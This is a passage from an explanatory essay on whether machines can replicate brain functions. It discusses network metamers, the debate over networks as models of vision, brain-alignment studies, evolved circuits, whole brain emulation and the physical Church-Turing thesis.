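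Later work supports this explanation. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that late-stage metamers of a single network were still unrecognisable, but that images made to be metamers for several networks at once could look natural. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a different search method and found more recognisable images that a network treats as equivalent, although other networks judged them rather than people. Metamers made from noise are therefore an unusual sample of the images a network treats as equivalent, but they still show that these networks and people give different outputs for some inputs. That difference matters if the function is defined over all possible images, but not if it is defined only over ordinary photographs.

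### The dispute over networks as models of vision

In 2023, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues published a general critique, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They identified three findings behind the claim that networks are the best models of biological vision: networks classify images most accurately, best predict people's errors, and best predict brain signals. They objected that good predictions on a fixed collection of images don't reveal which features produce them. If every boat in the collection is on water, a system that detects water and one that detects hulls will give the same answers. An experimenter could tell the two systems apart by showing them a boat on grass. Bowers and colleagues argued that networks poorly explain the results of psychological experiments that manipulate images this way.

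The journal published replies alongside the critique. Schrimpf and colleagues objected that the critics offered no better model and avoided public benchmarks. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of one network doesn't refute the approach. Summerfield and Thompson (2023) agreed in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream* that networks often miss known features of perception. They wanted to keep deep learning but use tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action.

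Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, went further than the critics in one respect, reporting that the mismatch with human strategies grew as networks became larger and more accurate. The 2026 silhouette results complicate this, since a few very capable models matched people's errors, though most didn't. Greater accuracy evidently neither ensures human-like errors nor rules them out.

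Bowers and colleagues responded in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) that they did not want to abandon networks and agreed that these would remain important. They still held that models should aim to explain rather than predict. This distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to understand vision, but less to an engineer who wants correct labels, unless the engineer also expects the network to recognize a boat on grass.

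### Comparisons with brain activity

Researchers often compare a network's internal representations with brain scans by using pairs of images. If a cat and a dog produce similar activity in the brain, while a cat and a truck produce very different activity, they check whether the same is true in the network. The representations can match even if no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron.

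The largest comparison so far, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It compared 630 language and vision models with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. Models that performed better tended to resemble the brain more, with a correlation of 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models. These correlations measure how closely performance and resemblance rise together across models, not how much any one model resembles the brain, so even the best model could resemble it only slightly. Because the people were looking at pictures rather than reading, the result for language models concerns the meaning of what people saw, not how they process sentences.

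The study also followed models through training, and found that a model's resemblance to the brain predicted its later performance better than its performance predicted later resemblance. The study takes this as evidence that artificial and biological systems converge on similar strategies. They may, but any system that handles natural scenes well has to distinguish animals from vehicles, and this alone would produce some resemblance. The scans are also coarse, since each measurement reflects the blood supply to many thousands of neurons.

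Other studies look at the language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal cortex that respond selectively to language. In work presented in November 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the match between language models and this network peaks relatively early in training, even though the models keep getting better at their tasks, according to the magazine Foom. An earlier comparison of 23 models, *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024), found that resemblance to brain activity increased with model size and the amount of training data. Both findings can be true, since one study followed models during training and the other compared finished ones. The match may plateau because later training mostly adds knowledge and reasoning, which the brain may handle outside the language network.

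Some evidence goes beyond correlation. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) describes how Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find sentences that strongly activated or suppressed the language network. This is a harder test than fitting existing data because the model had to predict responses to new sentences. It still doesn't show why brains and models match. Antonello and Huth have argued that they may share useful features of language without having the same computational objective.

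Grid cells are a case where a network and the brain can share a representation without sharing a mechanism. These neurons, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern. Researchers think they help the animal keep track of its position by adding up its movements. In 2018, a network trained on this task developed units that looked like grid cells. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found similar units in networks trained on other tasks, given suitable training settings. These results do not establish that the task itself leads to grid cells, in brains or in networks.

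Schaeffer and colleagues tested that conclusion in 2022 by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most didn't develop grid cells. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) explains that the cells appeared only with specific settings, including a particular way of encoding position in the training signal. The brain's solution was therefore one of many, and researchers had partly built it into the networks through their choices.

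According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), several kinds of network trained to track position produce grid cells. But none has been reported to use the mechanism in the leading models of the brain's circuit, which relies on cells that respond to position and direction together. So a network may show the same pattern of activity as the brain but produce it in a different way.

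### What a match is evidence for

Guest and Martin argue that researchers often draw too strong a conclusion from results like these. The researchers reason that if a network works like the brain, its activity will match brain data, and that since the activity does match, the network must work like the brain. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed the street.

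They also point out that researchers are inconsistent in taking a network's match with human data as a sign that it is like us, but seldom concluding that it is unlike us when a tiny change to a picture makes it mistake a panda for a gibbon. Instead, researchers propose adjusting the network. That is reasonable if networks are a family of hypotheses, as Golan and colleagues hold, but the unadjusted network has still failed to replicate human vision for images with such changes.

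One answer is that scientists rarely offer such matches as proof. A match can still be evidence, as a wet street is evidence of rain, and its strength depends on how often matches occur for other reasons. Suppose a researcher thinks a network has a 10 percent chance of using the brain's algorithm, and a 90 percent chance of showing a certain match if it does. If half of all networks with other algorithms would also match, finding the match raises the chance that this network uses the brain's algorithm to only about 17 percent. If just 2 percent of them would, the chance rises to about 83 percent.

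A match is therefore stronger evidence when systems that work differently would rarely produce it. Loose resemblance to brain scans rises with performance across hundreds of differently built models, so it is weak evidence for any particular algorithm. Matching people's errors is rarer, so it is stronger evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of networks with different settings, which is useful because it shows how often a feature appears and what it depends on.

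Guest and Martin accept that careful claims, worded with "may", can avoid the fallacy, but they insist that probabilistic reasoning also needs support from background facts. In an example they borrow from the philosopher John Norton, we can infer the melting point of all samples of a chemical element from one sample, but we can't do the same for wax, because waxes differ in composition. Nobody yet knows whether systems that recognise objects are more like an element or like wax. The networks that failed to recognise one another's metamers suggest that such systems are more like wax, at least in the details.

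In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard. A model would have to match people in both behaviour and internal representations, differing from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. Passing would make it much more likely that the model and the brain share an algorithm, but it wouldn't establish that they share a mechanism, as the grid cells illustrate.

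### Which kind of sameness a claim needs

Most claims that a machine has replicated a brain function don't require the machine to work like the brain. Using object recognition as the example, the table lists some common claims and the least demanding kind of sameness that would support each one.

| Claim | What it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do the job | Equal score | Many models match or beat people, even on some difficult images |
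| The system can stand in for people, for example to test whether a road sign is easy to misread | Output equivalence, within the range of differences between people | Four of 45 models matched people's error consistency on silhouettes; agreement is weaker elsewhere |
| The system will respond as people do to kinds of input that nobody has tested | Strong equivalence, or something close to it | Metamers count against it for the networks tested in 2023 |
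| The system encodes images as the brain does | The same internal representations | Partial matches with brain scans |
| The system shows what a drug or an injury would do to vision | The same mechanism, at least in the parts affected | Matches in behaviour or brain scans are not enough |

The argument from scale usually depends only on the first row, so evidence that networks see differently from people doesn't refute it. But its supporters can't then use the same success to claim that networks work like brains. They also have less reason to be confident about new situations, where a system that matches a person's score may give different answers unless it also uses the same algorithm.

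Replacing part of a brain is more demanding than building a separate system that does the same job. An artificial retina can work differently inside, without rods and cones, but its outputs have to match a real retina's closely enough for the rest of the brain to use them. The brain couldn't use accurate labels for photographs in place of those signals.

Judging a replica by whether it scores equally well also requires right answers, and mood has none. The only standard for a function like mood may be how a particular person, or people in general, would respond, so a replica would need at least output equivalence.

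## How much knowledge of the brain is needed

A system that only has to score as well as a person can have its own algorithm and its own mechanism. Its builders can therefore be ignorant of a good deal about the brain, though perhaps not of everything. "Knowing how the brain works" covers at least four kinds of knowledge, which are easiest to tell apart in a single ability, such as a woman's ability to recognise her friends' faces:

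- What the function is. She gets from the sight of a face to the right name, in most lighting and from most angles.
- The learning rule and the architecture, meaning how her connections change when she meets someone new, and the general layout of the tissue in which they change.
- The learned content, which is whatever now lets her tell Anna from Anna's sister.
- The wiring and the biophysics, meaning which cell connects to which, and how each cell responds to the signals it receives.

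An engineer who trains a face recogniser has to define the function and choose a learning rule and an architecture, though not necessarily the brain's. Training then supplies the learned content, and the engineer doesn't need to know the brain's wiring. Someone who copies the woman's brain cell by cell needs to know its wiring and biophysics in great detail, but perhaps doesn't need to know the rest.

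### A working circuit that nobody designed

An experiment from the 1990s shows that someone can build a working machine while understanding little about how it works. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes evolving a circuit on a chip whose logic cells a computer can reconfigure. He used 100 cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this couldn't be done. It would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had none, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the tones vary.

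A program generated fifty random strings of bits, loaded each onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. It kept the best string, bred the rest of the next generation by mixing and mutating strings that had scored well, and repeated this 5,000 times over two to three weeks. None of the first fifty circuits could do the task, but after about 4,100 generations the best circuit did it without visible error.

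Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells at constant values to find which cells mattered. Some were necessary even though no path of wires led from them to the circuit's output. He suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

He did have to know exactly what he wanted, though. The program added up the output voltage over five bursts of each tone, and scored each circuit in proportion to

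|k₁A − k₂B|

where A is the total for the low tone and B the total for the high one. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely passed its input straight to its output would score zero. Otherwise, the search got stuck on such circuits. In earlier attempts, he had recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, and these failed. The search needed a score that rewarded very small improvements. He could afford to know nothing about the mechanism because he could measure, in fine gradations, how well each circuit performed the function.

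### Knowing how a brain learns without knowing what it has learned

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes cites this circuit as a reason to expect that parts of the brain are just as hard to understand. A neuron has many effects besides its main one, and evolution may have put any of them to use. His biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crustaceans, a cluster of about thirty neurons that generates a rhythm. According to a history of neuroscience that he quotes, researchers have the full wiring diagram and have worked on the circuit for decades, but still can't fully explain how it works. Byrnes admits he hasn't checked this. He points out that the rhythm is simple and that a programmer could produce one with a single line of code.

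Of the brain's circuits, he is most confident that people can write their own code to perform the function of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model from them, and uses the model to choose actions that bring rewards. If he is right, a builder who knew the learning algorithm could ignore the learned content. For example, the builder wouldn't need to find out how a brain stores the difference between Anna and her sister, because a machine with the same algorithm could learn to tell them apart by meeting them.

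The rhythm is an easy case, however. Nobody has written readable code that recognises faces, and the people who train networks to do it can't work out from the weights how the networks do it. So a useful mapping can be very complicated even if the process that learns it is simple. This doesn't refute Byrnes's claim about the neocortex, which mainly concerns the learning process. But his claim depends on whether the neocortex has one compact learning algorithm and whether anyone can identify it. He calls his belief that researchers already vaguely understand it a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and acknowledges that many neuroscientists think understanding the brain will take centuries.

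He is much less confident about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which he thinks contain evolved instincts. An instinct might have survived because it helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in only 499, and there might be no simple description of what it computes. This is a minor problem for someone who wants a machine that can hold conversations and invent things, but a more serious one for someone who wants to replicate every function, because the hypothalamus and brainstem help to control sleep, hunger and body temperature.

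The economist Robin Hanson has argued that artificial ears show how partial knowledge can be enough. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve, without reproducing the physics of the inner ear. Hundreds of thousands of people use one. Its designers had to know which features of the signal the brain relies on, but could leave out nearly everything else about the tissue. The replica is imperfect, and Hanson expects that someone with one artificial ear and one natural ear could tell them apart.

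### What engineers took from brain research

Sutton grants that modern vision networks still have convolution built in, and that structure came partly from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found some cells that respond to an edge at one place and angle, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima imitated this arrangement in a network called the neocognitron, which alternates layers that detect a feature at every position with layers that tolerate small shifts. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network with a related layout to read handwritten digits. Its architecture came partly from the brain, but it learned its own filters through backpropagation, a method from calculus for working out how much each weight contributes to the error.

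Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, owes more to psychology. Experiments on conditioning suggested that animals learn most when a reward surprises them, and in 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this as an equation. Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to predictions that change from moment to moment. In the method that resulted, called temporal-difference learning, the surprise is

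δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the total reward expected from the previous situation, and V(s′) is the total expected from the new one. The factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a monkey expects 5 drops of juice in all, receives 2, and now expects 4 more. If γ is 1, δ is 2 + 4 − 5 = 1, so the first prediction was too low and should rise. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal this kind of error. Neuroscientists could interpret this signal because computer scientists had already written down the algorithm. Sutton's best-known method therefore counts against the idea that nobody needed to study how animals learn.

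The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is a better example for those who think such knowledge is unnecessary. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. For each word in a passage, the network calculates how relevant the other words are and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. Engineers call this operation "attention", but they developed it from earlier translation software. A major advantage was that graphics chips could do many of the calculations at once. The units still compute weighted sums, as artificial neurons have since the earliest models, but the designers didn't work from findings about how brains process language.

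In 2020, researchers at Google found that transformers with very little built-in knowledge of images could match convolutional networks if they trained on enough pictures. Convolution, a preference built into the network (an inductive bias), had apparently let networks learn from fewer pictures. Knowledge of the brain may therefore reduce the data needed for replication without being strictly necessary, at least for functions with plenty of examples to learn from.

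### Birds, planes and the brain's complexity

Kokotajlo argues that the brain would look just as complicated if its abilities were easy to replicate. He is responding to the many people who expect replication to be hard because the brain is vastly more complicated than a transformer. Even if a simple network ten times the brain's size were enough, evolution couldn't easily have produced one, because a brain that large would use ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would also give predators more opportunities. Evolution would instead have accumulated instincts, special-purpose circuits and other ways of saving resources, as it seems to have done.

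If the chance of finding a complicated brain is 99 percent when its abilities are hard to engineer and 97 percent when they are easy, then finding one multiplies the odds that they are hard by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Someone who started out undecided should stay almost undecided.

In Kokotajlo's comparison with flight, a sceptic in the 1890s could have objected that nobody knew how buzzards soar for miles without flapping. He and a research assistant collected figures on old engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment helped determine who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented. He regards the case as only weak evidence about AI, and would like someone to check whether other inventions with a biological counterpart followed the same pattern.

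Flight differed from most brain functions in two ways that helped its inventors. They knew the principle, since George Cayley had separated the problem of lift from that of propulsion around 1800. They also had a clear measure of success, because a machine either stays up under control or doesn't. The Wright brothers could also measure the lift of a small model wing in a wind tunnel. An engine's power and weight matter because of the principle of flight. Kokotajlo suggests that the corresponding variables for AI are the size of the network and the length of its training, but acknowledges in an appendix that he hasn't argued for this choice. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) remarked in *Whole Brain Emulation* that AI had no clear metric of how far it was from success.

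That objection is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2008. Researchers can forecast fairly well how much better a language model will predict text if it is made larger and trained on more data, so for that task size does seem to matter in the way engine power mattered for flight. The objection still applies to functions whose performance nobody can measure.

Planes also don't do everything birds do. Kokotajlo notes that they can't flap their wings, take off from rough ground or match a bird's energy efficiency. This doesn't weaken his conclusion, which is about AI powerful enough to transform society, but it means his analogy supports only the claim that some chosen functions can be replicated, rather than all of them.

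Kokotajlo also says that a good objection would name a property of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that researchers won't find it soon even with much larger networks and longer training. His example is learning from little data. Someone might argue that an AI can't run a company or an army if the world changes faster than it learns, and that decades of research haven't solved this problem. Kokotajlo thinks this argument has the right form but isn't yet convinced by it. An objection to the claim that machines will replicate *all* brain functions wouldn't need to show that AI needs to learn from little data, because doing so is itself a brain function.

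### The example of evolution

Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, which seems to show that understanding is unnecessary. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have argued on these grounds that human-level AI could be built fairly soon. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of the argument. In one, the success of a blind search suggests that the problem isn't too hard for clever engineers. In the other, engineers could rerun the search on fast computers, much as Thompson did with his circuit.

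Rerunning it would be extremely expensive, mostly because of the scoring. Testing a circuit took Thompson five seconds, but testing a design for a brain may mean letting it develop, learn and act. Shulman and Bostrom therefore estimate the cost of simulating the nervous systems that evolution tested. They start with 10^19 insects, generously credit each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to allow for other animals. This gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation has to run 10^9 times faster than life. With a very simple model neuron, which takes 1,000 operations per second, the total is

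10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 operations per second.

Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached about 10^16, and they judged that even a century of progress at the usual rate wouldn't close the gap.

Engineers could avoid much of this computation by selecting for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection also acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they can't tell which. Modern training also differs from evolution because it uses backpropagation to calculate how to change every weight at once, instead of trying random changes. The estimate is therefore no objection to training, but it does show that evolution's success alone doesn't make a search without understanding feasible.

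Both versions also assume that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. Our own existence is poor evidence for this assumption because of an observation selection effect. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone wondering about the odds would still live on a planet where it had evolved.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection effects. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you are one of them. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists, so your existence doesn't favour either result. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so tails becomes a hundred times as likely as heads. Applied to evolution, the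 Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion almost without looking at the evidence.

People who reject that assumption have to look for evidence that the selection effect can't explain. All observers will find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, but they won't necessarily find that complex learning evolved several times, as it did on Earth. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants, which separated from our ancestors more recently, are also very intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom caution that an octopus's brain might work in a way that doesn't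 scale up to human abilities, and that all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor.

The timing of intelligence on Earth is also evidence of how hard it was to evolve. Earth will probably stay habitable for up to about a billion more years. If intelligence had required many very improbable steps in sequence, the planets where it evolved would mostly have reached it closer to the end of their habitable period. With seven such steps, only 21 percent of those planets would have reached it as early as Earth did. The same kind of model suggests at most one very improbable step in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but don't refute it. They are more doubtful about how much computation it would take to rerun evolution.

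### A chip that people could copy but not explain

If searching blindly is impractical, researchers might try to learn the brain's methods from data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the usual ways of doing this on a device that engineers already understand completely. They chose the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

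"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a test that disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that many programs use. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude from the test that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

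Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Average activity across regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but they were mostly by-products. One method did identify the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but that does not come close to explaining how the processor works.

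Jonas and Kording recorded only the start-up of three games, and they accept that a chip isn't a brain. Neuroscientists can also choose tasks that isolate one operation, and might find an adder if they suspected there was one. The experiment is therefore a warning about collecting data without a hypothesis. It doesn't rule out discovering the brain's algorithms by other methods.

Their study was possible because a group called Visual6502 had already replicated the chip by copying it. The group photographed the silicon through a microscope, traced every connection, and wrote a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Building such a simulator doesn't require knowing which transistors form an adder, but it does require knowing what a transistor does. That was easy because the chip has only one type of transistor, which behaves predictably. The human brain has hundreds of types of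 neuron, and they respond to the same input with some randomness.

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that cognitive scientists confuse two incompatible activities when they talk about "reverse engineering" the brain. One is reproducing a substance. European potters spent centuries trying to make Chinese porcelain, and each match in whiteness, translucency or another property was a sign that they were getting closer. The other is reproducing a computer. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies set out to clone IBM's System/360, and production began by 1971. Some parts of the clones bore no relation to IBM's, and some were better. The clones succeeded if they ran software written for the IBM machines, so similar circuits would have been little evidence of success.

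Guest and colleagues argue that researchers who claim the brain is a computer, but count correlations with brain activity as progress, are treating it like porcelain. This fits the earlier finding that loose resemblance to brain scans is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. An engineer who wants only an equal score can accept the criticism. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to clone a whole brain the way the Soviet engineers cloned a mainframe. Those engineers had a library of programs with known correct results, and both they and the potters relied partly on industrial espionage. Nobody has a comparable library for the brain, or a design that could be stolen. Guest and colleagues also point out that even with good tests, a failure shows that something is wrong without showing what to fix.

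Copying a computer is not always sharply different from copying a substance. Visual6502 copied a computer by matching its physical structure, and the result ran the software. That worked because people already knew that transistor switching mattered and the colour of the plastic casing did not. Researchers who want to copy a brain first have to find out which of its properties matter.

### What copying a brain requires

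Sandberg and Bostrom make the distinction between simulation and emulation precise. Suppose that a system has a state x, which changes at each step according to a rule f and produces an output according to a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

where I is the input. A model that gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, simulates the system. It emulates the system if its rule for changing state is also the same, apart from how the states are labelled. An emulation therefore has much more in common with the brain than output equivalence requires.

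Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that builders need only a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. A model probably can't match the brain perfectly over time, because even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until two copies behave differently. They suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that it behaves as the original might have done.

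*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) calls the choice of which properties to copy "a crucial issue". The experts at the workshop behind the roadmap tended to favour detailed electrophysiology, which means closely modelling the electrical behaviour of individual cells. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute took this as its central assumption but allowed for an error of about one level of detail. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, thinks its report left out the main problem. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he says the report concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and didn't address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. Without that, one can't say how much detail is enough. In its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the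 Foresight Institute said it knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the field since the 2008 roadmap.

The right level of detail also depends on the function. A model with only synapses and spikes might reproduce a reflex but not hunger, which depends on hormones that reach neurons through the blood. So even builders who copy the brain need to define the function, both to decide what they can leave out and to recognise a failed copy.

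In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but it didn't show how strongly the connections act or how the individual cells respond. Researchers still had to discover both. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues had more success with the fruit fly. They built a model of its central brain from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Its connections excite or inhibit other neurons, depending on which chemical the real neuron is predicted to release. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding.

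That result is surprisingly good for such crude model neurons, and it suggests that for some functions the wiring matters much more than the biophysics. But feeding and grooming depend on short paths from sensation to movement. The model doesn't learn, and it leaves out hormones and much of the chemical signalling that changes how circuits behave, so we shouldn't expect it to reproduce how hunger changes a fly's priorities.

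Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined copying with training in the same year. They built a network from the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They didn't know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they trained the network to detect motion and let training fill in the missing values. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Knowing the circuit's function made up for the missing biophysics, because the researchers had good reason to think that the circuit detects motion and couldn't have chosen a training signal otherwise.

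Work on copying the circuit of the mouse visual cortex is at an earlier stage. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of this cortex, with more than 500 million synapses, along with recordings from more than 70,000 of its neurons as the mouse watched videos. In a companion study, Eric Wang and colleagues trained a deep network on recordings from several mice. The network predicted how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of image absent from its training, such as moving dots. It needed only a little extra data to do the same for a new mouse.

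Their network was trained to match the recorded activity of neurons and didn't copy their wiring, so it isn't an emulation. Recorded activity could also provide a standard for functions such as mood, which have no right answers, but only if researchers can record the cells involved over the hours or weeks in which a mood changes.

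## Whether a machine could compute every brain function in principle

Copying the circuits of a fly or a mouse into a computer makes sense only if a computer can reproduce what those circuits do. Many people think this holds for every function of every brain, and that one can show it without building anything. They argue roughly as follows:

- Everything that happens in a brain follows physical law.
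- A computer can simulate the processes that matter for a function, as accurately as the function requires.
- So for every function of the brain, some program gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to that accuracy.

Even some well-known critics of artificial intelligence accept that a machine could in principle compute every brain function. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could run a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of it, yet he thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain's operations.

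The argument doesn't require the brain to be a computer. Programs can simulate the weather, for example, even though few people think the weather computes anything. Anyone who believes in a non-physical soul will reject the argument at the start, but most of the dispute is about simulation.

### The Church-Turing thesis and its physical version

Searle supported his view with the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936. The thesis is that a Turing machine could work out anything that a clerk could by following exact instructions, without insight and with unlimited time and paper. A Turing machine reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape divided into squares, following a finite table of rules. Turing modelled it on a clerk doing sums with pencil and paper.

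The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can compute by following instructions, so it doesn't apply directly to neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that the arguments Church and Turing gave for it don't support claims about simulating physical systems. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls the mistake of thinking they do the Church-Turing fallacy. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, finds what may be the earliest example in John von Neumann, who wrote that a finite neural network can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously. But some functions that can be described this way can't be computed by any Turing machine. The standard example is the halting function, which takes any program and gives 1 if it eventually stops and 0 if it runs for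 ever.

The argument that a machine could compute every brain function needs a thesis about physical systems. One version, which Copeland and Oron Shagrir call the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, is that a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine, can simulate every finite physical system to any degree of accuracy. Whether this is true depends on the laws of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question.

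Most physicists seem to assume something like the physical Church-Turing thesis, which says that a computer could in principle compute the behavior of any physical system. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) says he knows of no proposed experiment that would fully specify a closed system's starting state, measure one of its properties later, and get a result that we could not, even in theory, have computed beforehand. He doesn't claim that the thesis is true of our universe.

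Theorists have suggested possible exceptions to the thesis. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation allows a wave to start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. István Németi and colleagues have described a computer that would use gravity's slowing of time to compute the halting function, and they think people might one day build it. Piccinini sees little reason to believe that neurons can use such exotic resources, since neurons are small and occupy a small region of ordinary space. The thesis is therefore more likely to hold for brains than for the whole universe.

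A computer that can simulate a system can't necessarily answer every question about it. A computer can run any program step by step, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Similarly, there might be no general method for telling whether an immortal brain would ever think a certain thought. For a mortal brain, a simulation could answer the question by running to the end of the brain's life.

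### How accurate a simulation has to be

A neuron's voltage varies continuously, while a digital computer stores a limited number of digits. Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine therefore can't simulate a continuous system perfectly. But if the voltage stays within a range of 100 millivolts and the program records it to the nearest millionth of a volt, there are 100,000 possible values, which fit in 17 bits. The rounding error is typically much smaller than the random fluctuations in the neuron's voltage.

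Rounding would stop a machine from computing the brain's functions only if the brain used infinitely many digits. Hava Siegelmann has shown that networks whose weights are exact real numbers can compute functions that no Turing machine can. For example, each digit of a single weight could record whether a different program halts, and a network that could read every digit would then have the answer for every program. In a brain, noise would obscure all but the first few digits, and Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a little noise of a common kind removes this extra power.

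Noise causes a different problem if it is truly random. As Piccinini notes, no Turing machine can compute the outcome of a random process, and a simulation can only show what might happen. For instance, a synapse may release its chemicals only 30 percent of the times a spike reaches it. A program that draws random numbers can simulate a release 30 percent of the time, but not on the same occasions. This meets the standard Sandberg and Bostrom suggest for emulations, so a definition only has to require that the outputs have the same probabilities.

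Piccinini warns that the claim that a computer can approximate every physical system "to any needed accuracy" depends on how close the approximation must be. If any approximation counts, however distant, the claim is trivially true. If only close ones count, it is substantial but much harder to assess. The required accuracy has to come from the definition of the function, so the argument can succeed for one function and fail for another that involves the same tissue. A simulated brain can name a chair even if the timing of countless spikes differs from the original. But to predict which words a particular woman will say next Tuesday, it would have to track her brain for days, and chaos probably makes that impossible.

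### A table with 2^64 entries

For any function with finitely many possible inputs, a program that computes it exists, and proving this requires no physics. For example, a function could take a picture of 8 by 8 pixels, each black or white, and return whether a particular man says it looks like a letter A. There are 2^64 such pictures, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A program that looks up his answer in a table of all the pictures would compute the function exactly, even if his brain reached those answers by a process that no computer could simulate.

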